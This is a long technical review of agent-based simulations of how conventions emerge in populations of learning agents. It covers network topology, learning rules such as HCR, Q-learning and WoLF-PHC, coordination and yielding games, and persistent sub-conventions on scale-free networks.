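Delgado also left open the effect of longer memories or other values of β. *Emergence of coordination in scale-free networks* (Delgado, Pujol and Sangüesa, 2003) returned to the scale-free case and, according to Urbano and colleagues, kept the same short memory. Urbano and colleagues found that HCR worked best when agents counted their last three plays instead of two. With that setting and populations of 100 to 1,000, scale-free networks again performed much like complete ones, although the team wanted results from larger populations before drawing a firm conclusion.

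They also tested a rule that needs no history of encounters. Each agent carries a number called its force, which starts at 0. An agent that meets a stronger partner with a different action copies both the action and the partner's force, and force rises when two agents with the same action meet. Agents that use a common action therefore tend to gain more force, which makes others more likely to copy them. Compared with HCR, this rule cut the number of meetings needed for agreement by 25% to 37% on complete and scale-free networks and by up to 80% on small-world ones. On rings of more than 500 agents, the gap was too large to plot. Some of the slowness that Delgado measured on poorly connected networks therefore comes from HCR, and a different rule can remove much of it.

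Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave agents a memory of the last 2, 5 or 10 interactions and found that longer memory made populations settle more slowly on networks with short paths and more quickly on the others. On those others, settling quickly meant that groups became fixed on different letters sooner, so the time a population takes to stop changing is a poor measure of how well it agrees.

### When one convention pays more

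In all of Delgado's 2002 experiments the two conventions were equally good, so only the speed of agreement mattered. In *The Role of Clustering on the Emergence of Efficient Social Conventions* (2005), Pujol, Delgado and colleagues made A the better choice. Two agents who both chose B still earned 1 each, and agents who chose differently still lost 1, but two who both chose A earned 1.5 or 2. Each population had 1,000 agents, which used HCR with a memory length of 10, equal to their average number of neighbours. The team varied the share of agents that started with B from 5% to 95% and ran each setting 20 times.

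Each network had a tipping point in the share of agents starting with B. The population converged on B if the share was above that point and on A if it was below. Near the tipping point, the result varied from run to run.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Tipping point if A pays 1 | If A pays 1.5 | If A pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | 0.67 | 50% | 90% | 90–95% |
| Small-world | 0.49 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
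| Scale-free | 0.04 | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Random | 0.01 | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of the same agent are also neighbours of each other. When A's payoff was 2, having about 15% of agents start with A was enough to convert a small-world network, while a scale-free network required about 40%. Long distances can't explain A's advantage in small-world networks, because those networks have short paths. Hubs don't seem to matter much either, since random networks have none and behaved like scale-free ones.

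The HCR totals suggest how clustering helps the better convention. When each match on A adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1, an A player's total stays positive as long as more than a third of its remembered partners also played A. A B player needs more than half of its partners to match. On a ring, agents at the border between a block of A and a block of B have about half their neighbours on each side. An A player there gains half a point per encounter on average, while a B player breaks even, so one unlucky run of partners can make the B player switch. The A block therefore tends to grow, and a few A players that happened to start next to each other can spread their convention around the ring. Montanari and Saberi's favoured convention spread through poorly connected networks in much the same way. In a random network, the first A players are scattered among B players and usually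 have too few A partners to keep playing A.

Pujol and colleagues adapted Delgado's mean-field equation to clustered networks. They assumed that a share of each agent's neighbours equal to the clustering coefficient plays the same action as the agent, and that only the rest resemble the wider population. For small-world networks, this gave tipping points of 68% and 83%, close to the 70% and 85% in the simulations. The equation was less accurate for rings. It gave 83% instead of 90% when A's payoff was 1.5, and no tipping point when A's payoff was 2, so that A should have won from any starting mix. The equation also implies that clustering slows agreement, which supports the second reading of Delgado's rewiring experiment.

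Scale-free networks reached agreement fastest whatever the payoffs, but they usually settled on whichever action had started with a clear majority. Rings were slowest when the conventions were equally good, but they overtook small-world networks when A's payoff was 2. A designer who expects a better convention to appear later may therefore prefer a clustered network, even if it is somewhat slower, while one who only needs quick agreement would do better with a scale-free network.

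Clustering also favoured the better convention in other simulations. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, found that clustering, and especially division into communities, had this effect in social networks. *Part IV. Games on networks* describes simulations in which agents had about ten neighbours each. Most runs approached the efficient state on a ring lattice but the inefficient one on a random network. In very dense networks, the arrangement of links made little difference.

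Real social networks often have both hubs and high clustering, but the standard scale-free model reproduces only the hubs. Pujol and colleagues cite clustering coefficients of 0.79 for film actors who have worked together and 0.59 for mathematicians who have written papers together, against 0.04 in their simulated scale-free network. Their finding that an inferior convention persists in scale-free networks may therefore not apply to groups like these.

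The advantage of clustering also depends on agents responding mainly to payoffs. In another set of simulations, the team made B worse but easy to imitate. After any encounter in which at least one agent had played B, both adopted B with a fixed probability, regardless of their totals. With a payoff of 2 for A and an imitation probability of 0.1, clustered networks still converged on A from any starting mix. At 0.4, they converged on B from any starting mix, while scale-free and random networks still reached A if fewer than a quarter of agents had started with B. On the ring, the outcome switched from A to B at an imitation probability of about 0.2.

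## Sen and colleagues: learning who yields from encounters with strangers

Delgado's agents followed rules written for choosing between A and B. Sandip Sen and colleagues at the University of Tulsa instead used general-purpose learning algorithms. These also produced conventions, but the slowest took about 500 times as long as the fastest. The team also considered encounters in which the two parties must act differently, as when two cars reach a crossing together and one has to give way.

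### One policy for every partner

*Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (Sen and Airiau, 2007) uses "social learning" to mean that an agent learns one policy, or way of choosing actions, from encounters with many different agents. The phrase usually means learning by watching others, which these agents cannot do because only the two agents in an encounter know what happened in it. Each partner is a random member of the population, and an agent cannot recognise one it has met before.

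This makes learning harder than in repeated play between two agents. A driver who keeps meeting the same driver can adapt to them and influence what they do next, while a driver among strangers can only learn how people tend to drive and has very little influence on any one of them. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007) noted in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* that it was therefore unclear in advance whether such learners would settle on useful policies.

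The agents know the payoff table and see what their partner did, but not the partner's payoff. HCR does not use the payoff table or the partner's action. Sen and Airiau let any agent meet any other and studied how the outcome depended on population size, the number of actions, the mix of learning algorithms and the presence of agents that never learn. In their simulations, populations converged on a convention, but two groups that rarely met could form different ones.

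### Why a crossing needs roles

When drivers choose a side of the road, everyone can follow the same instruction, such as "drive on the right". When two drivers meet at a crossing, telling both to do the same thing fails, because they collide if both go and neither moves if both yield. To decide who yields, they need some difference between them that both can see.

When two cars arrive from neighbouring roads, one driver has the other car on the right and the other driver has it on the left, so an agent can learn a separate policy for each position. In one version of a yielding game in *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games* (Sugawara, 2011), each driver gets 3 if exactly one goes, −5 if both go and −0.5 if both wait, so both do best when they use their positions to decide who goes.

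| Rule that every driver follows | Result | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | Both go | −5 |
| Always yield | Both wait | −0.5 |
| Yield to a car on the right, otherwise go | One goes | 3 |
| Yield to a car on the left, otherwise go | One goes | 3 |

The last two rules are the possible conventions. Without roles, identical drivers do best by going at random about 30% of the time, which earns them an average of only 0.57.

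Nothing within an agent links its two policies, but they come to fit together because a driver with a car on the left always meets a driver with a car on the right. Each policy therefore adapts to other agents' policies for the opposite position. Suppose all drivers start by going half the time. Going then has an average payoff of −1 and yielding has one of 1.25, so drivers in both positions learn to yield more often. Once fewer than about 30% of the drivers in one position go, those in the opposite position do better by going. If this happens first among drivers with a car on their right, the drivers facing them start to go more often, which gives the first group even more reason to yield, and the population ends up yielding to the right.

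Sen and colleagues also gave their agents two policies in the side-of-the-road game. The second policy does not help there, and each agent has to learn the same thing twice.

### Fictitious play and WoLF-PHC

The team compared Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action pays, with two other algorithms. One was fictitious play, which estimates what partners will do:

1. After each encounter, the agent records its partner's action.
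2. It works out the share of past partners that chose each action and treats these shares as the probabilities for the next partner.
3. It uses the payoff table to calculate the average payoff of each of its own actions, and plays the best one.

In the team's side-of-the-road game, two drivers get 4 each if they choose the same side and −1 each if they do not. If six of an agent's ten past partners drove on the right, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 = 2 for driving on the right and 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = 1 for driving on the left, so it drives on the right.

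The other algorithm was WoLF-PHC, short for "Win or Learn Fast, Policy Hill-Climbing", which Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso had developed. A WoLF-PHC agent keeps the same estimates as a Q-learner, but it also stores a probability for each action and changes these probabilities gradually:

1. The agent picks an action at random according to its current probabilities.
2. It updates the estimate for that action, as in Q-learning.
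3. It updates a record of the average probabilities it has used so far.
4. It uses its estimates to calculate what its current probabilities would earn and what its average ones would earn. If the current ones would earn more, it counts itself as winning.
5. It moves some probability to the action with the higher estimate, taking a small step if it is winning and a larger one if it is losing.

Suppose an agent estimates a payoff of 2 for driving on the right and 1 for driving on the left. It now drives on the right 40% of the time, and has averaged 50% so far. Its expected payoff is 1.4 under its current policy and 1.5 under its average policy, so it is losing. If the step size is 0.01 when winning and 0.04 when losing, the agent raises its probability of driving on the right to 44%. Had the current probability been 70%, the agent would have been winning and would have raised it only to 71%.

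WoLF-PHC learns more slowly when it is winning, which stops two learners from endlessly adjusting to each other's changes. With two players and two actions, it is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Mukherjee and colleagues note that nobody had shown whether this guarantee extends to social learning, so they relied on simulations.

### How fast 225 drivers agreed

In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed 225 agents on a 15-by-15 grid to play the side-of-the-road game. In each iteration of 225 encounters, every agent in turn met a random partner from its neighbourhood and then updated its policy once. The team considered a norm to have emerged when the average payoff reached 3.5.

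| Learners in the population | Iterations until a norm emerged |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | About 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | About 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | About 50,000 |
| Q-learning and WoLF-PHC | Within about 500 |
| Q-learning and fictitious play | Within about 500 |
| WoLF-PHC and fictitious play | About 2,000 |

Q-learners probably beat WoLF-PHC because they can change sides after one encounter, as soon as one estimate overtakes the other. A WoLF-PHC agent has to shift its probabilities step by step, and it takes its smallest steps when it is winning, as it usually is once a majority has begun to form and the agent is moving towards it.

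The figure of 50,000 iterations for fictitious play is harder to explain. In this game, an agent that counts past actions will choose whichever side most of its partners chose. This is the External Majority rule, which is equivalent to HCR in the matching game. With full histories, most of Shoham and Tennenholtz's populations largely agreed within an average of 16 plays per agent. Mukherjee and colleagues give their fictitious players a learning rate of 0.1, which plain counting does not need, so they probably used a variant that they do not describe in detail. The figure may therefore reflect their implementation more than fictitious play itself.

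Adding Q-learners to a population of fictitious players cut the time from 50,000 iterations to about 500, even though the remaining agents still used fictitious play. This suggests that the delay came from producing a clear majority, since fictitious players followed one quickly enough once it existed.

When the population included all three types of learner, the time fell between those of the two slowest pairings. The team also ran populations in which a quarter of the agents used HCR with a memory of 25 encounters and the rest used the other three algorithms in equal shares. The results followed the same pattern.

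HCR depended on the other learners more in this game than it would have with payoffs of 1 and −1. An agent gains four times as much from a match as it loses from a mismatch, so it can keep a positive total while disagreeing with most of its partners. If it has driven on the left in all of its last 25 encounters, it switches only when fewer than five of those partners also drove on the left. A population of only HCR agents could stay split for a very long time. In the mixed population, the other learners could form a majority large enough to make the remaining HCR agents switch.

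### What an average payoff of 3.5 requires

If a share m of encounters match, the average payoff is 4m − (1 − m) = 5m − 1, so an average of 3.5 means that 90% of encounters match. This is stricter than requiring 90% of agents to be on the same side. If 90% of agents drive on the right and meet at random, only 82% of encounters match, and the average payoff is 3.1. Most researchers count agents, as Kittock did for T90, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes a norm as having emerged once "a sufficient fraction of agents follow it".

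Q-learners meet the criterion only if almost all of them agree. Because they explore at a rate of 0.1, their choices match in only 90.5% of encounters even if every agent prefers the right, for an average payoff of 3.525. A single agent that preferred the left would lower the expected average to about 3.49. If agents never explored and met at random, as many as 11 of the 225 could drive on the left and the population would still meet the criterion.

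A run could also reach 3.5 by chance before everyone agreed, because with 225 encounters in an iteration, its average payoff typically varies by about 0.1 from the expected value. The team's 2007 paper reduced this variation by averaging 50 runs. Averaging makes the test demanding in another way, because one run still at the starting payoff of 1.5 would keep the Q-learners' average below 3.5, at 3.48, even if the other 49 had fully agreed.

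The criterion is less reliable when agents meet only their nearest neighbours. If the grid's edges wrap round, as in the 2007 paper, and drivers in one band of rows use the left while the rest use the right, each agent on a border has three neighbours who agree with it and one who does not. Mismatches would then make up 6.7% of encounters, so agents that did not explore would earn an average of 3.67 and pass the test without sharing a convention. With exploration at 0.1, the average would be 3.26 and they would fail. The team also looked at the agents' policies directly, and in the runs where it reports the outcome for the whole population, all the learners settled on the same side.

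### Fewer neighbours, faster agreement

Mukherjee and colleagues varied how far an agent could look for a partner, from a distance of 1, which gave it four neighbours, to 15, which gave it the whole population. They measured distance as rows plus columns. They report 35 and 99 neighbours for distances of 5 and 10, but this definition gives 60 and 184 on a grid that wraps round. A neighbourhood of 184 is most of the population, which may be why distances of 10 and 15 gave such similar results.

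Agents with four neighbours agreed soonest, whether they used Q-learning or WoLF-PHC. Agents in the three larger neighbourhood sizes took longer, and their speeds hardly differed. When the team let agents choose partners from farther away but made nearer ones more likely, they agreed at an intermediate speed. In populations with three or more kinds of learner, neighbourhood size made no clear difference.

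The result surprised the team, who had expected small neighbourhoods to develop rival conventions that would take time to resolve. They attributed the speed to repeated encounters between the same agents. An agent with four neighbours picks each of them about once every four iterations, while an agent that can meet everyone picks a particular partner about once every 224. Neighbours can therefore influence one another quickly, even though they do not recognise each other.

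Part of the advantage of small neighbourhoods may come from using average payoff as the measure, since it rises when blocks of neighbours agree, even if different blocks disagree and the population has no common convention. But in the one run for which the team compared policies, many more of the agents with four neighbours had settled on a side by iteration 480, which suggests that the effect is real on a grid of this size. Kittock and Delgado found the opposite on rings.

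### Drivers who never learn

The team replaced some WoLF-PHC learners with fixed agents, which always drove on the right. The neighbourhood distance was 5, and the fixed agents were placed as far apart as possible. One fixed agent had no visible effect on how quickly the population agreed. Two made agreement faster, a third added little, and four made it faster again. Four agents are less than 2% of the population, so a small minority can speed up agreement if it is consistent while everyone else is undecided. Mukherjee and colleagues also concluded that a few fixed agents can bias which side the population chooses, but they do not report how often each side won.

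They then tried two fixed agents that disagreed, one always driving on the left and one always on the right. In every run, all the learners adopted the same side, though they had expected each fixed agent to win over its neighbours. Each side won about equally often. When the right won, even an agent next to the fixed left-hand driver learned to drive on the right, although it had only four neighbours. If the other three drive on the right, its average payoff is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 = 2.75 on the right and 0.25 on the left, so it does better on the right despite occasional collisions with the fixed driver.

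Separate groups can sustain different conventions because their members mostly meet others from their own group. If everyone in one group drives on the left and everyone in another drives on the right, a member has no reason to switch as long as more than half of its encounters are within its own group, so the split lasts once it exists. A split is less likely to form if the groups meet often, because each group's early preferences influence the other.

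Fixed agents may also be able to overturn a convention that already exists. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) describes work by Marchant and colleagues in which a small number of fixed agents disrupted an established norm on a network whose links changed over time. The whole population eventually adopted the fixed agents' norm.

### Sugawara's narrow road

When drivers meet at a narrow stretch of road, one of them also has to give way, but if they fail to settle who goes first, they stay where they are and have to choose again. Sugawara simulated 20 cars driving in each direction around a ring road with four narrow places. A car could proceed or stay. There were five types of agent with different payoffs, and every car in a given society was of the same type.

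| Type | Both proceed | It proceeds, the other stays | It stays, the other proceeds | Both stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Moderate | −5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Selfish | −5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Generous | −5 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Self-centred | −5 | 3 | −5 | −0.5 |

Only the generous agents have no preference about which car goes first. The normal, moderate and selfish agents prefer to go first, but do better to stay if the other car proceeds. A self-centred agent ranks letting the other car through as low as a deadlock, so in a single encounter it does at least as well by proceeding as by staying, whatever the other car does.

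Sugawara measured how long cars took to complete a lap, averaged over 1,000 trials. In every society except the self-centred one, lap times fell as the agents learned. The agents therefore learned to give way despite some conflict of interest, provided that waiting was better for them than a deadlock.

Sugawara concluded that even selfish agents can develop stable norms. Lap times are only indirect evidence of this, because they show that cars resolved their conflicts faster but not that one direction always had priority. Always giving one direction priority would also be less fair than a convention for a crossing. A driver at a crossing sometimes has the other car on the left and sometimes on the right, so the waiting evens out. On Sugawara's road, cars never change direction, so the same 20 cars would always have to wait.

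### An equation for the outcome

Simulations can miss rare outcomes, so Brooks, Iba and Sen (2011), in *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, built a model simple enough to analyse. Each of n agents has a probability of driving on the right, which the team calls its bias. At each step, two random agents meet. If they choose the same side, each agent's probability of choosing it again rises by a fixed amount x. If they choose different sides, each agent's probability of repeating its choice falls by x.

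A mismatch leaves the average bias unchanged, because one agent moves towards the left and the other towards the right by the same amount. The average moves only when two agents match. If the average bias is p, the probability P(p) that everyone ends up driving on the right satisfies

P(p) = (1 − p)² × P(p − 2x/n) + 2p(1 − p) × P(p) + p² × P(p + 2x/n)

The three terms cover a match on the left, a mismatch and a match on the right. The team sets P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1, since the population has already converged in both cases, and solves for all the values in between. The equation for the expected number of encounters has the same form, with 1 added for the current encounter.

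At p = 0.6, the probability of a match is 36% on the right and 16% on the left, so the average tends to move further to the right. On average, one side's lead grows in proportion to its size. With 100 agents and x = 0.01, the equations give about 4,000 encounters from a starting bias of 0.6 and about 13,000, or 260 per agent, from an even start. An even start takes longer because the population must first drift away from balance by chance.

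Brooks and colleagues compared the model with 100,000 simulations for each starting bias. The model predicted the winning side almost perfectly and the time somewhat less accurately. However, they write that populations starting anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 reached each convention in at least about 1% of simulations, which is hard to reconcile with the equation. With 100 agents and x = 0.01, the equation gives the less favoured side about a 2% chance of winning from a start of 0.51 and practically no chance from 0.55.

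They also tried a proportional rule, in which an agent changes its bias more when it chooses the side it already prefers. Under this rule, the outcome was uncertain only between about 0.49 and 0.51. In a typical run, the average stayed almost still for long periods and then moved suddenly. During the still periods, most agents had biases close to 0 or 1, where a few changes in one direction could cancel many in the other. The timing of the sudden moves could not be predicted from the model.

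Differences in the agents' initial biases mainly affected how quickly they reached agreement. When half the agents began with a bias above 0.5 and half began equally far below it, the odds of each convention hardly changed, but agreement could take much longer. When a minority strongly favored one convention, the majority weakly favored the other, and the average bias was near 0.5, the imbalance also affected which convention emerged.

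Brooks and colleagues proved that, under both rules, the population is certain to end up with everyone always driving on the left or everyone always driving on the right. From any other state, some possible series of encounters leads to one of these outcomes. The agents then stay there, because an agent with a bias of 0 or 1 no longer tries the other side. The proof assumes that any two agents can meet, so it does not cover agents on a network, where two who disagree may not be linked.

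## Villatoro and colleagues: why the last tenth of a network may never agree

Kittock and Delgado ended their simulations when 90% of agents used the same action. This saves computing time and matters little if the remaining agents are only slow to adopt it. Daniel Villatoro and Jordi Sabater-Mir, of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, worked with Sen to study what happens after that point. On scale-free networks, they found that some of the remaining agents had settled on the other action and kept it for as long as the simulation ran.

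### The case for counting everyone

*Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence* (Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen, 2011) argues that 90% agreement is not a convention, because by definition the whole population has to share one. This argument is weak on its own, since most people would call driving on the right a convention even in a country with a few persistent offenders. But the 90% threshold also has a practical problem. The other 10% may keep a different convention from the majority, called a sub-convention. More time may then not bring them into agreement, and T90 doesn't show whether this has happened.

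The majority action can also change. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir required unanimity in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence* (2009) because they had seen populations pass 90% on one action and then switch to the other, under certain reward rules and on certain networks. *Effects of interaction history and network topology on rate of convention emergence*, a workshop paper by Villatoro, Malone and Sen from earlier that year, shows a milder case, in which one population on a ring lattice leaned towards B at first, wavered, and ended on A.

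Unanimity has to mean that all agents prefer the same action, not that they all play it at a given moment. Most agents in these studies explored by choosing at random 25% of the time, so with two actions each played against its preference 12.5% of the time. Unanimity is also a strict criterion, because a population with one holdout fails it just as one split in half does. It therefore helps to know what share of agents agreed, as well as whether all of them did.

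### Rewarding agents for their past

The 2009 study introduced a reward meant to reflect the lasting nature of social pressure. In the matching game a payoff depends only on the current encounter, but people also judge one another by what they have done before. Villatoro and colleagues therefore gave each agent a memory of its own last M actions and used both partners' memories to calculate the reward:

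1. The program adds up how often the two agents have played A and how often they have played B. The action with the higher total is the majority action, and a coin toss decides a tie.
2. An agent that has just played the majority action receives its own share of the pair's majority actions.
3. An agent that has just played the other action receives 0.

Suppose M is 5. Agent 1 remembers four As and one B, and agent 2 remembers two As and three Bs. Together they have played A six times and B four times, so A is the majority action.

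| | Reward for playing A | Reward for playing B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (four As, one B) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (two As, three Bs) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0 |

Neither reward depends on what the partner plays in this encounter. If both agents play B, they match but receive nothing, and if agent 1 plays A while agent 2 plays B, agent 1 still receives 0.67. The rule rewards agents for following the pair's habits, and gives the most to agents whose own habits are consistent.

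Villatoro and colleagues placed Q-learning agents with no initial preference on ring lattices, scale-free networks and a design of their own, the "fully connected stars" network. In this design, a few hubs are all linked to one another, and each hub is also linked to several leaves, agents with no other neighbour. The team compared it to a close-knit group of researchers, each with their own students. They averaged 25 runs for each setting.

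### Memory and neighbourhood size

Longer memories slowed agreement on every network. Villatoro and colleagues attributed this to smaller rewards, but their formula does not make rewards smaller as memory grows. Two agents that have only ever played A receive ½ each whether they remember five actions or fifty. Inertia is a more likely cause. An agent that switches from always playing B to playing A must play A three times before it fills most of a five-action memory, and 26 times for a fifty-action memory. Until then, its history still counts towards B, both for itself and for its partners.

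On ring lattices, agreement came sooner when each agent had more neighbours, up to about 30% of the population. Beyond that, extra neighbours made little difference. The network's diameter follows a similar curve. With 100 agents, it is 50 links when each agent has two neighbours, 10 when each has ten, and 4 when each has thirty. After that it can fall only slightly. This fits Kittock's conjecture about diameter, but it is the reverse of what Mukherjee and colleagues found on their grid.

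Villatoro's doctoral thesis, *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies* (published under the name Villatoro Segura, 2011), extends the experiments to more than two actions and more than two players. Agents took longer to agree when they had more actions to choose from, especially in small neighbourhoods, because more rival local conventions could form. When each agent had close to the minimum number of neighbours, games with an odd number of players took longer to produce a convention than games with an even number.

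The thesis explains this with five agents in a row, where agents 1 and 2 prefer A, agents 4 and 5 prefer B, and agent 3 is undecided. In three-player games, A players outnumber agent 3 when it plays with agents 1 and 2, and B players outnumber it when it plays with agents 4 and 5. Agent 3 can therefore switch between A and B indefinitely, while the agents on either side never have a reason to change. With an even number of players there can be a tie, and the random choice that breaks it sometimes lets one side's convention spread to agents on the other side.

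### When both partners learn

Villatoro and colleagues also compared populations in which both agents updated their estimates after an encounter with populations in which only the agent that started it did. On a complete network, populations agreed sooner when both learned, partly because this doubled the number of updates per step. On ring lattices with small neighbourhoods, populations agreed later when both learned, because neighbours quickly confirmed each other's choices and formed local conventions that were hard to undo.

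On scale-free and fully connected stars networks, populations in which both partners learned did not reach full agreement. The team wrote that they had never before seen stable sub-conventions coexist in their research on norms.

To see how a hub can hold out, suppose that hub 1 and its three leaves prefer A, hub 2 and its three leaves prefer B, and the two hubs share a link. At each step every agent starts one encounter with a random neighbour. A leaf has only one neighbour, so it always picks its hub. Hub 1 then has the following average number of encounters to learn from in each step:

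| Who learns | Encounters with its own leaves | Encounters with hub 2 | Share with its own leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent that starts the encounter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both agents | 3.75 | 0.5 | 88% |

With ten leaves per hub, the shares rise to 91% and 98%. When both partners learn, the hub therefore learns almost entirely from its leaves, which interact only with it.

The memory-based reward makes hub 1 even harder to convert. Suppose hub 1 remembers four As and one B, while hub 2 remembers four Bs and one A. Each action then totals five, so a coin toss decides which is the majority action. Hub 1 is rewarded for B only if it tries B, which it does 12.5% of the time, and the toss also picks B. Both happen in about 6% of its meetings with hub 2. Even then its reward is only 0.2, because only one of the five remembered Bs is its own, whereas the reward for playing A with a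 leaf that also favours A is about 0.5. To switch to B, hub 1 would need several meetings in which it was rewarded for B, and several in which it played A and lost the toss, before its leaves restored its estimate of A.

When only the agent that started the encounter learned, a hub had fewer meetings with leaves between its meetings with the rival hub, so sub-conventions could break up. Sub-conventions lasted longer when agents had longer memories. Networks of fully connected stars took the longest to agree, followed by scale-free networks.

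The team then tried multiplying each reward by the partner's number of links, so that a meeting with a hub counted for more than a meeting with a leaf. This sped up agreement on scale-free networks when both partners learned. On fully connected stars networks, it helped only when one partner learned. The hubs in those networks all have the same number of links, so none has more influence than the others, and they still have to resolve their differences by chance.

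The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. In their workshop paper, Villatoro and colleagues counted a convention as established at 90% agreement, and in their simulations scale-free networks coped with larger populations much better than ring lattices did, as Delgado had found. A few months later, they required 100% agreement and reported that scale-free populations in which both partners learned never reached it. The comparison is not exact, because the workshop version also rewarded agents that had not played the majority action.

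### Claws and caterpillars

The 2011 study showed that a lasting split does not require the memory-based reward. Each population of 100 agents used one of three methods: HCR with a memory of five plays, Q-learning with the memory-based reward, or Q-learning with an ordinary reward for matching. Villatoro and colleagues report that about 99% of the scale-free networks they generated did not reach full agreement within a million steps, whichever method the agents used.

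Once agreement had stopped spreading, the team looked for what the holdouts had in common. They found two basic forms of what they called self-reinforcing substructures, groups of agents that could support one another's choices against everyone else.

A claw consists of a central agent and its dependants, agents that can reach the rest of the network only through the centre. The centre has more dependants than links to the outside. The published definition mistakenly reverses this comparison, but the example beside it has three dependants and one outside link. A dependant can be a single agent, the start of a chain or the centre of a smaller claw.

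Suppose that the centre and its three dependants all play B in the matching game, while the neighbour outside plays A. If the centre meets its four neighbours equally often, three in four of its partners play B:

- If it keeps playing B, it earns 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 on average.
- If it switches to A, it earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

Each dependant meets only the centre, so it earns 1 by playing B and would lose 1 by playing A. If all four switched together, the centre's average would rise to 1 and the dependants would lose nothing, but none of them gains by switching first. With exploration at 25%, the centre's averages shrink to +0.375 for B and −0.375 for A, so B is still better. Exploration can in principle break up a claw through a long run of unlikely encounters, so the team calls these sub-conventions metastable, meaning that they last a very long time but are not strictly permanent.

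A caterpillar is a row of linked agents, any of which may have dependants or whole claws attached. Its members also support one another along the row. For instance, an agent at the end may have one dependant and one outside link, which is too few dependants for a claw. But if the next agent in the row also plays B, two of the end agent's three neighbours agree with it, so it earns +0.33 by keeping B and −0.33 by switching.

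Such groups lose little by disagreeing with the majority. If a network has 100 agents and 99 links, and three claws of four agents each play B while everyone else plays A, twelve agents are outside the convention but only three of the 99 links join agents that disagree. If the same twelve agents could meet anyone, about 21% of encounters would be mismatches. A test based on average payoff would therefore barely detect the claws. They would matter a great deal if a message had to cross the whole network in one format, but much less if agents only ever dealt with their neighbours.

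### Do these structures explain the failures?

Villatoro and colleagues call claws and caterpillars the main reason why the last 10% is so hard to win over, but they found these structures in only 74% of the networks they generated. If 99% of networks failed, at least a quarter of all the networks failed without containing either structure, so claws and caterpillars cannot explain every failure. Larger groups with few links between them might also keep different conventions, much like the two intertwined groups that Castellano and Pastor-Satorras observed. Some populations may also have still been moving slowly towards agreement when the simulations stopped after a million steps.

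The 74% figure is puzzling. The settings in Villatoro Segura's thesis indicate that each new agent joined the network with a single link. A network grown this way has no loops, and about two-thirds of its agents have only one neighbour. Any agent with three links is then the centre of a claw, because two of its branches can serve as dependants and the third as the outside link. Nearly every such network should contain a claw, so the count must have used a stricter definition or networks with more links. Delgado's scale-free networks had about 12 links per agent and would have had far fewer places for a claw to form.

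An experiment with fixed agents gives better evidence that the structures matter. In the thesis, between 5% and 75% of the agents in scale-free networks always played the same action, and these fixed agents were either hubs, leaves or chosen at random. At shares up to 45%, agreement spread furthest when the fixed agents were hubs. At 65% and above, fixing the leaves worked much better. When most leaves already agree, they bring their hubs into agreement, but fixed hubs may have little effect on a small group several links away.

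Villatoro then placed the fixed agents inside the self-reinforcing structures, at the points on the most paths between other agents. This worked better than the other placements. A designer who can control only a few agents may therefore gain more by finding the groups likely to resist the convention than by choosing the best-connected agents.

Sen's group published further experiments in 2014, in which agents again learned from encounters with random neighbours. Populations always reached a convention on random, complete and ring networks, but stable sub-conventions formed on scale-free networks. The result for random networks is a little surprising because, according to the 2011 study, claws and caterpillars occur there too. They should be rarer in random networks with many links per agent, where very few agents depend on a single neighbour.

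### Letting agents change partners

The team assumed that agents cannot change their own rewards, and looked instead for ways to change whom they met or what they saw. They called these methods social instruments. One of them was rewiring, in which an agent drops a neighbour after too many failed encounters and forms a new link. The number of failures it accepts first is its tolerance. The team tried three ways of choosing the new neighbour:

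- **Random rewiring:** the agent links to anyone in the population.
- **Neighbour's advice:** it asks a neighbour with the same preference to suggest another agent that also shares it. If there is none, it chooses at random.
- **Global advice:** the system picks a random agent with the same preference. This requires central knowledge of everyone's preferences, so the team used it only for comparison.

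Global advice generally produced the fastest agreement, and neighbour's advice did better than random rewiring. When a population is evenly divided between two actions, a randomly chosen partner has only about an even chance of sharing the agent's preference. On scale-free networks, populations that had failed to agree in a million steps without help agreed in fewer than 80,000 on average with it, at tolerances between 500 and 4,000 failures.

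But rewiring also split the networks. With either random rewiring or global advice, scale-free networks always ended up in more than one piece. Neighbour's advice produced slightly more pieces, and at low tolerances many of them were small. A claw can split off because its centre fails most often with the neighbour outside the claw, and so drops that link. If the centre then links to another B player within the claw, the whole group loses its connection to the rest of the network.

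A group in that position can keep its own convention indefinitely without any failed encounters. Mismatches can therefore fall after rewiring because agents who disagree have stopped meeting, even though they still disagree. Ring lattices with ten neighbours per agent also broke into pieces. Those with thirty could stay connected at the right tolerance, but they took longer to agree because an agent whose neighbours followed another convention had more links to replace one by one.

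### Looking beyond the neighbourhood

The other instrument, observation, leaves the network unchanged. At each step, an agent has a certain probability of observing the most recent actions of up to ten others. If it does, it reinforces the most common one. It can observe random agents, its own neighbours, or one random agent and that agent's neighbours.

Looking at its own neighbours helped an agent least. The centre of a claw would see three B players and one A player, which it already knows from its own encounters, whereas looking at ten random agents would give it new information. If 90% of the population prefers A and everyone explores at 25%, about 80% of recent actions are A, and a random sample of ten has an A majority about 97% of the time. Looking at a random agent and its neighbours worked about as well as looking at ten random agents.

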